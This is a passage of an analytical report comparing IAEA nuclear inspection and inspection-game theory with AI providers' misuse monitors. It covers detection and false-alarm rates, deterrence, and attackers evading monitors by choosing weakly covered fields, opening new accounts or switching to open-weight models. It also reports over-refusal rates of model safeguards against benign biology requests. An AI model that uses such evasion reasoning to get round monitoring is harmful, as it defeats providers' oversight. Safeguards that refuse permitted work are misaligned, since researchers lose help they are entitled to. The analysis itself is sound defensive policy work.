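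Providers can measure the false-alarm rate well. Nearly all their traffic is innocent, so they can run a monitor on it for a month and count the flags, as Anthropic did. This count doesn't show how many attackers the monitor missed. In the two-stage example, 23 malicious users remain undetected. By the IAEA's formula for sampling cans, a provider would have to review almost 150 million randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including one of those users, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the account as malicious.

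A more practical option would be for a provider to have testers pose as attackers on ordinary accounts for several weeks, without telling the reviewers. Each tester would be one trial of the whole process, from the first flag to the final decision. Catching all 29 testers in a group that used different approaches could support a claim of 90% detection, though only for attackers like them.

### The cost to innocent users

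With a single stage, employees would have to read conversations from 1.2 million innocent people every week. Many of them may have asked about an illness or a confidential research project. An automated second stage protects their privacy by dismissing most false alarms before a person reads anything, so it is worth having even if staff could manage the workload. But the software still has to process everyone's messages.

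The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the provider responds. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, limit access to its most advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. It acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A provider could reasonably accept many false alarms for a measure that only withholds an answer, but very few for a ban or a report to the police. The IAEA similarly distinguishes an anomaly from an accusation, but in AI monitoring even the first false alarm harms a user who is blocked.

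False alarms mostly affect biologists. In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards did not allow 4.7% of benign requests. If refusals were independent, a researcher who made ten such requests a week would have a 38% chance of at least one refusal that week, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of ChatGPT agent, experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious about safe biology.

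Some refusals to help with legitimate work are deliberate. OpenAI's monitor blocks some laboratory help for ordinary users, such as troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, although many people who need this help are doing medical research. A provider that counts only departures from its own policy as false alarms will leave these cases out. It should also measure and report how often it blocks people with a legitimate purpose, for instance by asking practising biologists to submit their everyday questions.

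OpenAI's main remedy is an access programme for vetted life-science organisations, which can receive some of the answers that the monitor would otherwise block. OpenAI still monitors their users and withholds the most dangerous help. Moving known researchers into such a programme also reduces false alarms among the remaining users, because it removes many of the people most likely to cause them. But access is through institutions, so an independent researcher or a student at a university that has not joined would still face the ordinary restrictions.

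## When the risk of detection deters

A monitor that catches 90% of attackers may also deter others from attacking. Nuclear safeguards, too, aim to deter through the risk of detection. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), in the early 1960s the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies of how large this risk must be to deter, and mathematicians have worked on the question ever since.

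### How high the risk has to be

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and somebody who may have a reason to break the rules. In the simplest version, a violator gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses L if somebody does. Complying brings neither a gain nor a loss. If the chance of detection is p, a violation is worth this much on average:

(1 − p)G − pL

The result is negative, so that complying is the better choice, when:

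p > G/(G + L)

The necessary detection probability therefore depends on how the loss compares with the gain:

| Loss if detected | Detection probability that deters |
|---|---|
| 9G | Above 10% |
| G | Above 50% |
| G/9 | Above 90% |

A 90% chance of detection is far more than is needed to deter an attempt in the first row, but not quite enough in the last. Someone who loses nothing by being caught will try whenever the chance of detection is below 100%.

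False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter a violation, because a party that complies may be accused anyway. If an innocent party loses F from a false alarm, which happens with probability α, deterrence in Avenhaus's model requires p > (G + αF)/(G + L). If L is 9G, F is 2G and α is 5%, the threshold rises only from 10% to 11%. It would rise much further if false alarms were frequent or very damaging.

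Research on ordinary crime generally finds that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher sentence. The formula gives the same ranking. If the chance of detection p is 20% and the penalty L is three times the gain G, a violation is worth 0.2G on average. Doubling the penalty lowers this to −0.4G, while doubling the chance of detection lowers it to −0.6G, because detection also takes away the gain. The gap may be even larger for real offenders, since many of them probably don't know what the sentence would be.

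*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls a safeguards system effective if it deters the state from diverting nuclear material, and efficient if it does so at the lowest cost. By this definition, a monitor with a 60% detection rate can be effective against people with a lot to lose, while even a 95% rate can fail to deter people with almost nothing to lose. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) distinguishes the technical parameters of an inspection model from the political ones. Inspectors can calculate the chance of missing a diversion, but they can only guess how much a government values a bomb or fears sanctions.

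### Where and when to look

Avenhaus applies the model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so both choices cost the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, that chance would be 5%. Munich's real figures roughly fitted this rule. Avenhaus suggests that the inspectors still lost money partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them in time.

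The inspector in this game also has a reason to stop inspecting, because checking tickets wastes money when every passenger pays. But if inspections stop, passengers stop paying. The inspector can avoid this by announcing a level of inspection and committing to it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. An AI provider whose reviewers rarely find a malicious user has a similar reason to cut the review team, and would need a similar commitment to keep it.

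Inspectors who can't check everything also have to decide where to go. In a simple example, they can afford to visit only one of two plants, and a visit is certain to detect any violation there. A violation is worth 3 units at plant A and 1 unit at plant B, and the penalty is 3 units at either. The deterrence threshold is therefore 3/(3 + 3), or 50%, at plant A and 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, at plant B. These add up to 75%, so one visit is enough to deter violations at both plants. The inspectors could choose at random, with a 60% chance of visiting A and a 40% chance of visiting B.

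If the penalty were only 1 unit, the thresholds would be 75% and 50%. No way of dividing a single visit could then deter both violations, so deterring both would require more money for inspections or a larger penalty. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study this kind of problem for two inspected parties, including how much effort it takes to deter violations when inspections can miss them.

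A uniform standard would waste effort in this example, because requiring at least a 50% chance of detection at both plants would use up the whole visit, although 25% is enough at plant B. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* models random inspections across a country's nuclear industry as a game and concludes that the IAEA should not apply the same minimum detection probability to every fuel cycle. The best distribution of effort also depends on what the violator wants. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, simulated a uranium enrichment plant and found that the best strategies for both sides changed with how much the state valued the quantity and the quality of the material it could obtain.

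An AI provider's scarce resource is reviewers' time. The same reasoning suggests that reviewers should read a larger share of flagged conversations in fields where an attacker has the most to gain. But they should read some in every field, because attackers would move to any field they knew nobody checked.

Unpredictable timing helps too. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a plant with a final inspection at the end of the year, which is certain to reveal any violation, and one earlier inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If the inspectors always make the earlier visit at mid-year, a state can start a violation in January or just after the visit and have six months before detection. The inspectors' best plan is to choose the first date with a probability of 1/3, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/6. The state can then expect at most 5.5 months before detection. If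 the earlier inspection has a 10% chance of missing the violation, the best probabilities change and the state can expect at most 5.8 months.

This is a small improvement, but the plan's probabilities do not depend on the state's gain or penalty, so inspectors can follow it without knowing either. They do need to know both to predict whether the state will comply. In this example, it complies if the penalty is more than about 1.8 times the gain from each undetected quarter.

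If the operator sees every inspection and knows how many there will be, the risk of detection disappears after the last one. Krieger and Avenhaus conclude that such a scheme does not deter. When only the average number is fixed, the operator can never be sure that the inspections are over, though they may cost more. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* argues that the IAEA should take the deterrent effect of unpredictability into account when it decides how many short-notice inspections to make at plants handling low-enriched uranium.

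### What a government stands to lose

In 1983, the IAEA was cautious about its own deterrent effect. It explained that it could adjust the probability of detection but could not know how a state perceived the risk or what penalties other governments would impose. Detection by itself "might not represent a meaningful risk" to a state that did not expect effective sanctions.

The IAEA had reasons to doubt formal sanctions, because collective sanctions by the League of Nations against Italy in 1936 and by the United Nations against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective. It expected the individual reactions of other governments to matter most, but governments are very reluctant to say in advance what they would do. A state considering diversion therefore has to guess L, the loss it would suffer if detected, and a state with powerful friends may guess that L is small.

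A government's estimate of p may also be lower than the IAEA's goal. In 1981 the agency carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort specified in its arrangements with member states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, up from 39% in 1979. The agency said it still largely met its goals for quantities at most of the sensitive plants, but a government could see how often inspectors came.

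Forty years later, the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary, but expects it to increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. It is reasonable to expect an increase, but nobody has reliable values for G and L, so the 90 to 95% goal cannot come from the threshold formula.

The historical record doesn't settle how well deterrence works. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. That could be because the threat of inspection worked, because few governments wanted a bomb, or because those that did preferred another route. In 1983 the IAEA described successful deterrence as making other routes preferable, such as withdrawing from the treaty or building secret plants. Iraq's covert programme came to light in 1991.

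If governments punished countries on suspicion alone, they would punish many for something they had not done. The introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) cites a study of the 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, and three only considered one. A country that expected punishment regardless would also have less reason to comply.

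Imposing a penalty can also be hard on those who impose it. In the same collection, Amanda Moodie Muldowney notes that attributing a violation burdens the victim and the international community as well as the violator, and she expects that building an effective system of accountability will take a long time.

### What an AI user stands to lose

Inspection games have mostly been used to model governments and companies, so applying them to the users of AI systems is an extrapolation. But the formula applies to anyone who weighs a gain against a risk, and under it deterrence depends heavily on what happens after detection.

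Losing an account is a small loss for somebody who can open another one. Criminal prosecution is a large loss, but it requires the police to know who the user is. As an illustration, let a ban cost the user 0.1G and a prosecution 9G, and let the police prosecute every detected user whom the provider can identify:

| Share of detected users identified | Average loss | Needed detection rate if detection stops the plan | Needed detection rate if the user keeps the gain |
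|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1G | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.0G | 50% | No rate is enough |
| None | 0.1G | 91% | No rate is enough |

Checking customers' identities can therefore deter misuse as much as a large improvement in the monitor. In this example, a provider that knew every user's identity would deter them with a detection rate of just over 10%, while one with anonymous users would need more than 91%.

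The last column covers a case missing from the simple game, where the user already has the harmful answer when the monitor detects the request. If that answer is all the user needs, the penalty is the only loss from detection. The user then gains G − pL on average, and the threshold becomes G/L. When the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection doesn't deter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* addresses a related problem by adding to the inspection game a critical time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to meet its objectives. A provider can avoid the case in the last column by blocking the answer, or by intervening before the user can act on it.

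A weak penalty also lets people try again. If a banned user opens a new account, the monitor, like a barrier, has to stop every request. Over ten independent attempts, a monitor with a 90% chance of detecting each one has only a 35% chance of detecting them all.

To be deterred, a would-be attacker must believe that providers will do what they have said they may do. Publicly known convictions would make the threat of prosecution more credible than OpenAI's statement that it may notify the police in egregious cases does. Stored conversations could help prosecutors because they can be evidence of what a person intended, as well as drawing attention to the account. But a request alone may not be a crime, and a prosecutor might need proof of further preparations.

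Some attackers accept capture or death, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection treats states and nonstate actors differently. In its first essay, Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that groups with an apocalyptic vision may not respond to the incentives that influence governments, so the most effective strategy against them is to limit their capabilities. States have the money and expertise to get around such limits, so they recommend changing states' incentives instead.

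*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* reaches a similar conclusion about terrorists hiding a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Its model suggests that inspecting only some containers could deter them in theory, but that inspecting all of them is probably necessary unless the defender can retaliate severely. An AI provider that screens all its traffic already inspects 100% of it, but does not detect all misuse.

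A person who is ready to die may still want the attack to succeed, so the prospect of failure could deter them even if prison does not. Blocking an answer essential to the attack would then matter more than any penalty. But the threat of failure only deters if the defence is good. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that relying on this threat while defences against biological weapons are generally weak may encourage states and terrorist groups to acquire such weapons.

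### Whether to publish the detection rate

Whether detection deters a user depends on how likely the user believes it is. If a 50% chance of detection would deter a user, publishing a monitor's true rate of 80% prevents an attempt when the user had believed the rate was 30%, but publishing a true rate of 30% causes an attempt when the user had believed it was 80%. A provider with a good monitor therefore has more reason to publish its rate than a provider with a poor one, and users may come to take an unpublished rate as a sign of a poor monitor.

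The inspection games support announcing how thorough the checks are but keeping secret which items the inspectors will choose. The IAEA publishes its sampling formula, but a state that knows the formula still can't tell which cans the inspectors will open. Fare dodgers in Munich had an advantage over such a state because they could recognise the inspectors.

This division protects an AI classifier less well, because the classifier doesn't choose at random. If the provider published detection rates by language, subject or method, attackers would choose the area with the lowest rate, just as a state would choose the plant with the least inspection. An overall rate would reveal much less. The provider could also select a small share of accounts at random for closer review and announce that it does so. Even users who had learned what the classifier misses would then face some risk of detection.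 However, this would expose innocent users' conversations, and the chance of selecting any one account would be tiny on a large service.

Providers also have a commercial reason to exaggerate their detection rates, so the public can rely on a published rate only if someone independent has checked it. The rate will deter attackers only if they believe it. The provider should say what kind of attackers the rate describes and whether it counts attempts or people, since one figure can be 90% when the other is 35%.

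On balance, a provider has good reason to publish an overall detection rate that outsiders have verified, and to share details of the system's weaknesses only with those who need them to check or improve it. The case for publishing is weaker if the rate is low, because the announcement could invite attempts at misuse. The public would still have an interest in knowing the rate, but the provider should first strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model.

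### Two attempts and a thousand

The number of attackers matters when the risk of detection does not deter them. At a detection rate of 90%, the expected number of misses is 0.2 for two attempts and 100 for 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 19% for two attempts and practically 100% for 1,000.

Most missed attempts would probably fail for other reasons, such as a lack of skill or materials. If N is the number of attempts and h is the chance that an undetected attempt leads to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is:

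N × (1 − p) × h

If h is 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.002 for two attempts and 1 for 1,000 attempts. An expected number of 1 means a 63% chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

The same calculation can start from an acceptable level of risk and find the share of attempts that the monitor may miss. Suppose a society accepts 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, or roughly one in a thousand years. If h is still 1%, the monitor may miss 5% of attempts when there are two a year, but only 0.01% when there are 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that its monitor's miss rate is no higher than 0.01%, a provider would need almost 30,000 independent test cases without a miss. No provider could realistically run that many, so providers would have to reduce the number of attempts or the harm that each could do.

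The IAEA can state a miss rate of 5 to 10% without implying that disasters are likely, because few governments are in a position to divert enough material for a bomb. The same rate could be intolerable for an AI service with thousands of determined attackers but acceptable for one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

Deterrence changes N, so a better monitor can reduce misses in two ways. The following example has 1,000 people considering an attack. Of these, 600 would lose 9G if detected, 250 would lose G, 100 would lose G/9, and nothing deters the remaining 50:

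| Detection rate | People who try | Expected misses | Expected misses without deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| 20% | 400 | 320 | 800 |
| 60% | 150 | 60 | 400 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |

Raising the detection rate from 5% to 20% cuts the expected number of undetected attempts by two thirds, mostly because 600 people no longer try. Above 95%, a higher detection rate deters no one else in this example, so further progress depends entirely on catching or blocking the 50 people who still try.

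These figures assume that everybody knows the detection rate and calculates correctly. They also assume that a deterred person gives up, though some may switch to a model that nobody monitors. The people who are not deterred are likely to be more dangerous than average. If h is 0.1% for the 950 people who can be deterred and 5% for the other 50, a 20% detection rate leaves 2.3 expected catastrophes, of which the 50 account for 2.0. At 95%, the figure falls to 0.125. In this example, better detection of the few determined attackers removes most of the danger, even though deterrence prevents most of the attempts.

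If a provider flags fewer attempts after improving its monitor, people may have given up, or they may have learned to avoid detection. Hidden testers can help distinguish between these explanations, because a provider that still catches the testers has some evidence that its monitor still works.

A provider can judge whether a miss rate is tolerable only if it also estimates how many attempts there will be and how much harm a missed attempt could do. Both estimates will be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more. If the expected harm is acceptable even at the high end, the provider can defend its miss rate. If it is acceptable only at the low end, the provider is relying on there being few capable attackers, and should have evidence for that before it releases the model widely.

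## Activity outside the monitored system

A person who expects an AI provider to catch them may switch to an unmonitored model, just as a government that expects inspectors to notice a diversion of nuclear material may build a secret plant instead. A detection probability of 90% applies only to activity inside the monitored system. In 1991, the IAEA learned that Iraq had carried out extensive nuclear work outside the system it monitored.

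### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares 100 full cans of plutonium and four are empty, the declaration is incorrect, and random checks can reveal this. If the state also has an undeclared store, the declaration is incomplete. Even checking all 100 cans would not reveal that store, because it is not on the list from which the checks are drawn.

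The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires safeguards on all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. But according to *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012), the IAEA long took its mission to cover only declared material and facilities, which left out other research, industrial and military sites.

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the material that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they learned that Iraq had secretly enriched uranium and experimented with reprocessing in other buildings at the same centre.

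Even if the earlier inspections had been flawless, they might not have revealed any of this. Roberts judged that the IAEA had apparently met its formal timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while those states carried out illegal nuclear work, though the detailed evaluations are not public. In 2011 Herman Nackaerts, then the head of IAEA safeguards, said that the system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective". He noted that the major cases had arisen in states with few nuclear facilities. An agency that allocates inspections by how much nuclear material states declare will spend the least time in such states.

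### The response to Iraq

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which was meant to produce proposals within two years. Some of the resulting measures needed no new legal authority. One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles the cloths pick up. A few particles can show that somebody enriched uranium in a building, and roughly to what level, long after the equipment has gone.

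Other measures needed each state's consent. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more about its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of important equipment. The state also gives inspectors "complementary access" at short notice to places outside the routine inspections, including some where it has declared no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, 144 states had a protocol in force by June 2025.

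South Korea provides some evidence that the protocol works. While bringing its protocol into force in 2004, it revealed that its scientists had enriched uranium in unreported experiments as recently as 2000 and done other undeclared work as far back as 1979. Roberts calls this a deterrent "of sorts". But South Korea volunteered the information, so the case does not show that the protocol would expose a government determined to hide something.

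The IAEA uses this extra access to reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country has remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw this conclusion only if it has found no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or work anywhere in the country. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the declared material had remained in peaceful use.

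The IAEA inspects declared sites less often in a state that has earned this conclusion. Critics think this makes the system vulnerable. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that fewer inspections are safe only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country and the state cannot send diverted material to a second country for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable. Roberts adds that a state could accept the protocol, qualify for fewer inspections and then divert material.

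### Planning against every route to a weapon

The IAEA now decides where to look using acquisition path analysis, which lists the routes by which a state could plausibly obtain weapons-usable material. A state might take material from a declared plant, use a declared plant for secret work, import material without reporting it, or process material in a hidden plant. Most routes combine several of these steps.

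In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Experts grade each step from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. Software then finds and ranks every possible route. The chance of missing a whole route is the product of the chances of missing each step, assuming these are independent.

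Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the removal of used fuel from a declared store, and a 20% chance of finding any one hidden facility. A state could divert the used fuel and separate its plutonium in a hidden plant, or it could also make the used fuel in a hidden reactor:

| Chances of detection | Chance of missing diversion plus hidden plant | Chance of missing hidden reactor plus hidden plant |
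|---|---|---|
| As above | 8% | 64% |
| Declared store improved from 90% to 99% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Hidden plant improved from 20% to 50% | 5% | 40% |

Better inspection of the declared store leaves the state almost no chance of succeeding by the first route but doesn't affect the second. A better chance of finding the hidden plant helps against both routes, because both pass through it.

### Why nobody knows the chance of finding a hidden plant

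The figure of 20% is made up, and nobody has a good way to replace it. A hidden plant can be anywhere in a country, evidence of a secret import can be anywhere in the world, and it isn't clear in advance which clue will matter. Specialists had long considered the probability impossible to estimate. Listner and colleagues wanted an estimate because without one the IAEA cannot easily justify how it divides its budget between declared sites and the search for undeclared ones. They considered four methods.

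The simplest way to estimate the chance of detection at undeclared sites is by analogy with declared ones. If the full set of measures gives a 90% chance at declared sites, the IAEA could assume that the full set also gives 90% at undeclared sites, and that half of the measures would give 45%. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that validating these numbers is hardly possible.

Another method uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a certain kind of purchase occurs in 80% of states with a secret enrichment plant and in 5% of states without one. If inspectors initially put the chance that a state has such a plant at 1%, the purchase raises it to 14%. If they started at 10%, it rises to 64%. If the IAEA raised an alarm whenever the probability exceeded 50%, it would therefore treat these two states differently on the same evidence. To avoid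 discrimination, it would have to start from the same probability for every state, which, as Listner and colleagues say, hardly reflects reality.

The IAEA could also estimate its detection rate from past cases by dividing the number of violations it detected by the total, but there are very few cases. Of Roberts' four cases, the IAEA detected one, North Korea, which gives a rate of 25% with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 81%. This estimate may also be too high, because the total leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered yet.

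The last method divides the agency's analysis into five stages, from planning the work to passing on the results, and estimates the errors in each. If each stage had an independent 10% chance of losing the vital clue, the process would miss 41% of secret programmes. The method helps to identify weak stages, but someone still has to estimate the error rate for each one.

In practice, the IAEA appears to be choosing a different kind of target. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, reports that the agency's presentations suggest it would set targets for how often it carries out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits such as complementary access. Arno, of the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, used several fictional states to test a way of setting priorities. The states had different capabilities, and only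 some had an Additional Protocol.

A target for how often the IAEA searches is weaker than a target for the probability of detection because it measures effort. Analysts could examine satellite images of a country every month and overlook the same building each time. But the IAEA can at least check whether it has done the work it planned, and readers are less likely to mistake a frequency target for an assurance that the agency would find a hidden plant.

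### Who found the secret programmes

| Case | Who exposed it | How late | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | US intelligence, then inspectors with wider powers | Around 1991, roughly a decade into the programme | Inspectors dismantled it on the Security Council's orders |
| North Korea | IAEA inspectors, helped by US satellite images | 1992, within months of the first inspections | Referral in 1993, freeze from 1994 to 2002, nuclear test in 2006 |
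| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group | 2002, about 17 years after enrichment work began | Referral and first UN sanctions in 2006 |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli and US intelligence | 2007, shortly before it could operate | Israel bombed it; referral in 2011, no Security Council action |
| Old undeclared sites in Iran | IAEA inspectors, partly following Israeli information | 2019–2020, more than 15 years after the main programme ended | Finding of non-compliance in 2025, referral in 2026 |

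The IAEA's clearest success at detecting undeclared activity was in North Korea. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, and US satellite images revealed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. The plutonium predated the inspections, so North Korea had declared too little rather than diverted material that inspectors were already monitoring. When the IAEA asked to inspect the two sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

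The IAEA was less successful elsewhere. Libya announced its weapons programme in 2003, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known of it already. In Syria, Israel destroyed a building before the IAEA knew about it. Syria allowed the agency one visit, in 2008, when it found uranium particles. The agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

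Governments and opposition groups therefore made most of the initial discoveries. But an accusation based on secret intelligence is easy to dispute. According to Roberts, when intelligence agencies gave the IAEA documents in 2011 about foreign help for Iran's weapons research, Iran delayed an international response by questioning the anonymous sources and calling the matter political. Inspectors can collect physical evidence, which other governments have more reason to trust than another government's accusation.

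In the latest Iranian case, Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad in 2018. The IAEA gained complementary access there and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, at sites that included Varamin. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, so inspectors could no longer make complementary access visits.

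### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the bombing of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The highly enriched uranium that the agency can no longer verify was therefore part of a declared stock it had recently measured. The agency has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels.

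An enrichment plant at Isfahan fits neither category well. Iran declared it in June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, but inspectors have never seen it. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A declaration does little to reassure other countries if inspectors cannot check it.

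After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, the IAEA regained access to most of Iran's undamaged facilities for a time, but it received no report on the damaged ones. War broke out again in February 2026. As of November, inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power plant but had no information on the status of any other declared facility. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports that Russia, Iran and China want an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume in full.

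The agency still has partial information. It believes that more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock has not moved since before the attacks.

### When detection leads nowhere

In Iraq, the IAEA failed to detect the programme, but the response was thorough once inspectors had found it. In North Korea, the agency found the discrepancy within months, but governments failed to stop the programme in the 14 years before the first nuclear test. Faster or more sensitive inspections would have made little difference to that outcome.

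The old Iranian sites involve both a failure to detect the work in time and a slow response. The IAEA found the particles long after the work had ended, and the Board then took more than five years to find Iran in non-compliance. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board postponed the report to the Security Council three more times. It voted for the referral in September 2026, by 23 to three with eight abstentions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions. Roberts proposes that governments agree on penalties before any particular country is accused, which would at least make such delays harder to justify.

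A forceful response can also damage detection. Military attacks on Iran twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran now cites the threat of further attacks as its reason for keeping inspectors out. Banning an AI user carries a similar but smaller risk, because the user may continue elsewhere, where the provider can no longer see their activity. In grave cases, a provider should therefore preserve its records and contact the police before or when it closes the account.

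### AI models that nobody monitors

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no record of what people ask it and cannot close an account or recall the copies. For misuse safeguards, such a model is equivalent to an undeclared plant, although using the model is usually legal and its users have no duty to report anything.

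Open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones, but not by long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. The UK's AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, but only for cybersecurity tasks. Neither estimate covers how far open models lag in helping with a biological or chemical weapon. An open model could lag further there if its developer left dangerous material out of its training data, or hardly at all if the remaining difficulty lies in laboratory work.

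Such models limit what a provider can claim. If a provider receives 40% of all misuse attempts and detects 90% of those, it detects 36% of the total. Raising its detection rate to 99% would increase this to only about 40%. The provider does not know its share of attempts, so it cannot calculate the overall rate, just as the IAEA cannot calculate its chance of finding a hidden plant. The provider can say that it found no misuse on its own service, but that is closer to the IAEA's narrower conclusion about declared material than to its broader one.

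### Does monitoring still help?

One view is that monitoring becomes futile once a good alternative to the monitored service exists. Only careless attackers would stay on the service, while innocent users would still face false alarms and lose privacy.

The IAEA is more hopeful about its own system, since it counts deterrence as successful if a state turns to other routes. Those routes are usually slower and more expensive, and they give others another chance to notice. By the same reasoning, monitoring AI would be worthwhile if it forced attackers to use weaker models.

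Which view is right depends on how much weaker the alternative is. Let *s* be an attacker's chance of success with the best monitored model if nobody intervenes, let *u* be the chance with the best unmonitored one, and let *p* be the chance that the monitor detects and stops the attacker. An attacker who cares only about success will switch to the unmonitored model when:

p > 1 − u/s

If *s* is 4%, an invented number, this gives:

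| Chance of success with unmonitored model | Detection rate above which the attacker switches | Lowest chance of success that monitoring can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 4% | 0% | 4% |

In the last row, the two models are equally useful and monitoring achieves nothing against this attacker, as the pessimists say. In the first row, monitoring cuts the attacker's chance of success by three quarters. But in every row, raising the detection rate past a certain point doesn't help, even if the monitor becomes perfect, because the attacker has already switched to the unmonitored model.

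Real attackers are not so well informed. People like the hundreds who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons may use the service they know or underestimate the risk of detection, so a monitor that detects more than the table's threshold is still useful against them.

The lag also makes the protection temporary. If a closed model becomes able to give a particular kind of dangerous help in January, an open one may be able to do so by May with a four-month lag, and a patient attacker can wait. The delay is still useful if others spend it preparing defenses. In cybersecurity, where AISI measured the lag, four months may be enough to repair many of the weaknesses a new model can find. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a biological threat would usually take longer.

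A secret nuclear plant is also easier to detect than a person running a downloaded AI model at home, who leaves few traces. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large equipment and can produce detectable emissions, so a state that avoids IAEA inspection still risks discovery by satellites and spies.

AI may reduce this second chance of discovery in the nuclear field too. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI could replace some of the specialists a weapons programme needs and, together with new manufacturing methods, make the programme less conspicuous. They model a race between the ability to hide a programme, which starts at an illustrative score of 20, and the ability to detect one, which starts at 50. The ability to hide grows steadily with commercial technology, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis.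 For example, the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A response that slow in AI would span 18 four-month periods.

On balance, the hopeful view holds as long as closed models give substantially more dangerous help than open ones. A provider should have evidence that they do. Although it cannot promise to find misuse on other systems, it could borrow the IAEA's use of frequencies and promise to test the best open-weight models every three months on the same dangerous tasks as its own. If the open models perform equally well on a task, blocking that task on the provider's service has little effect on a well-informed attacker, and the provider should concentrate on tasks where its own models are still better.

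### Several accounts and several providers

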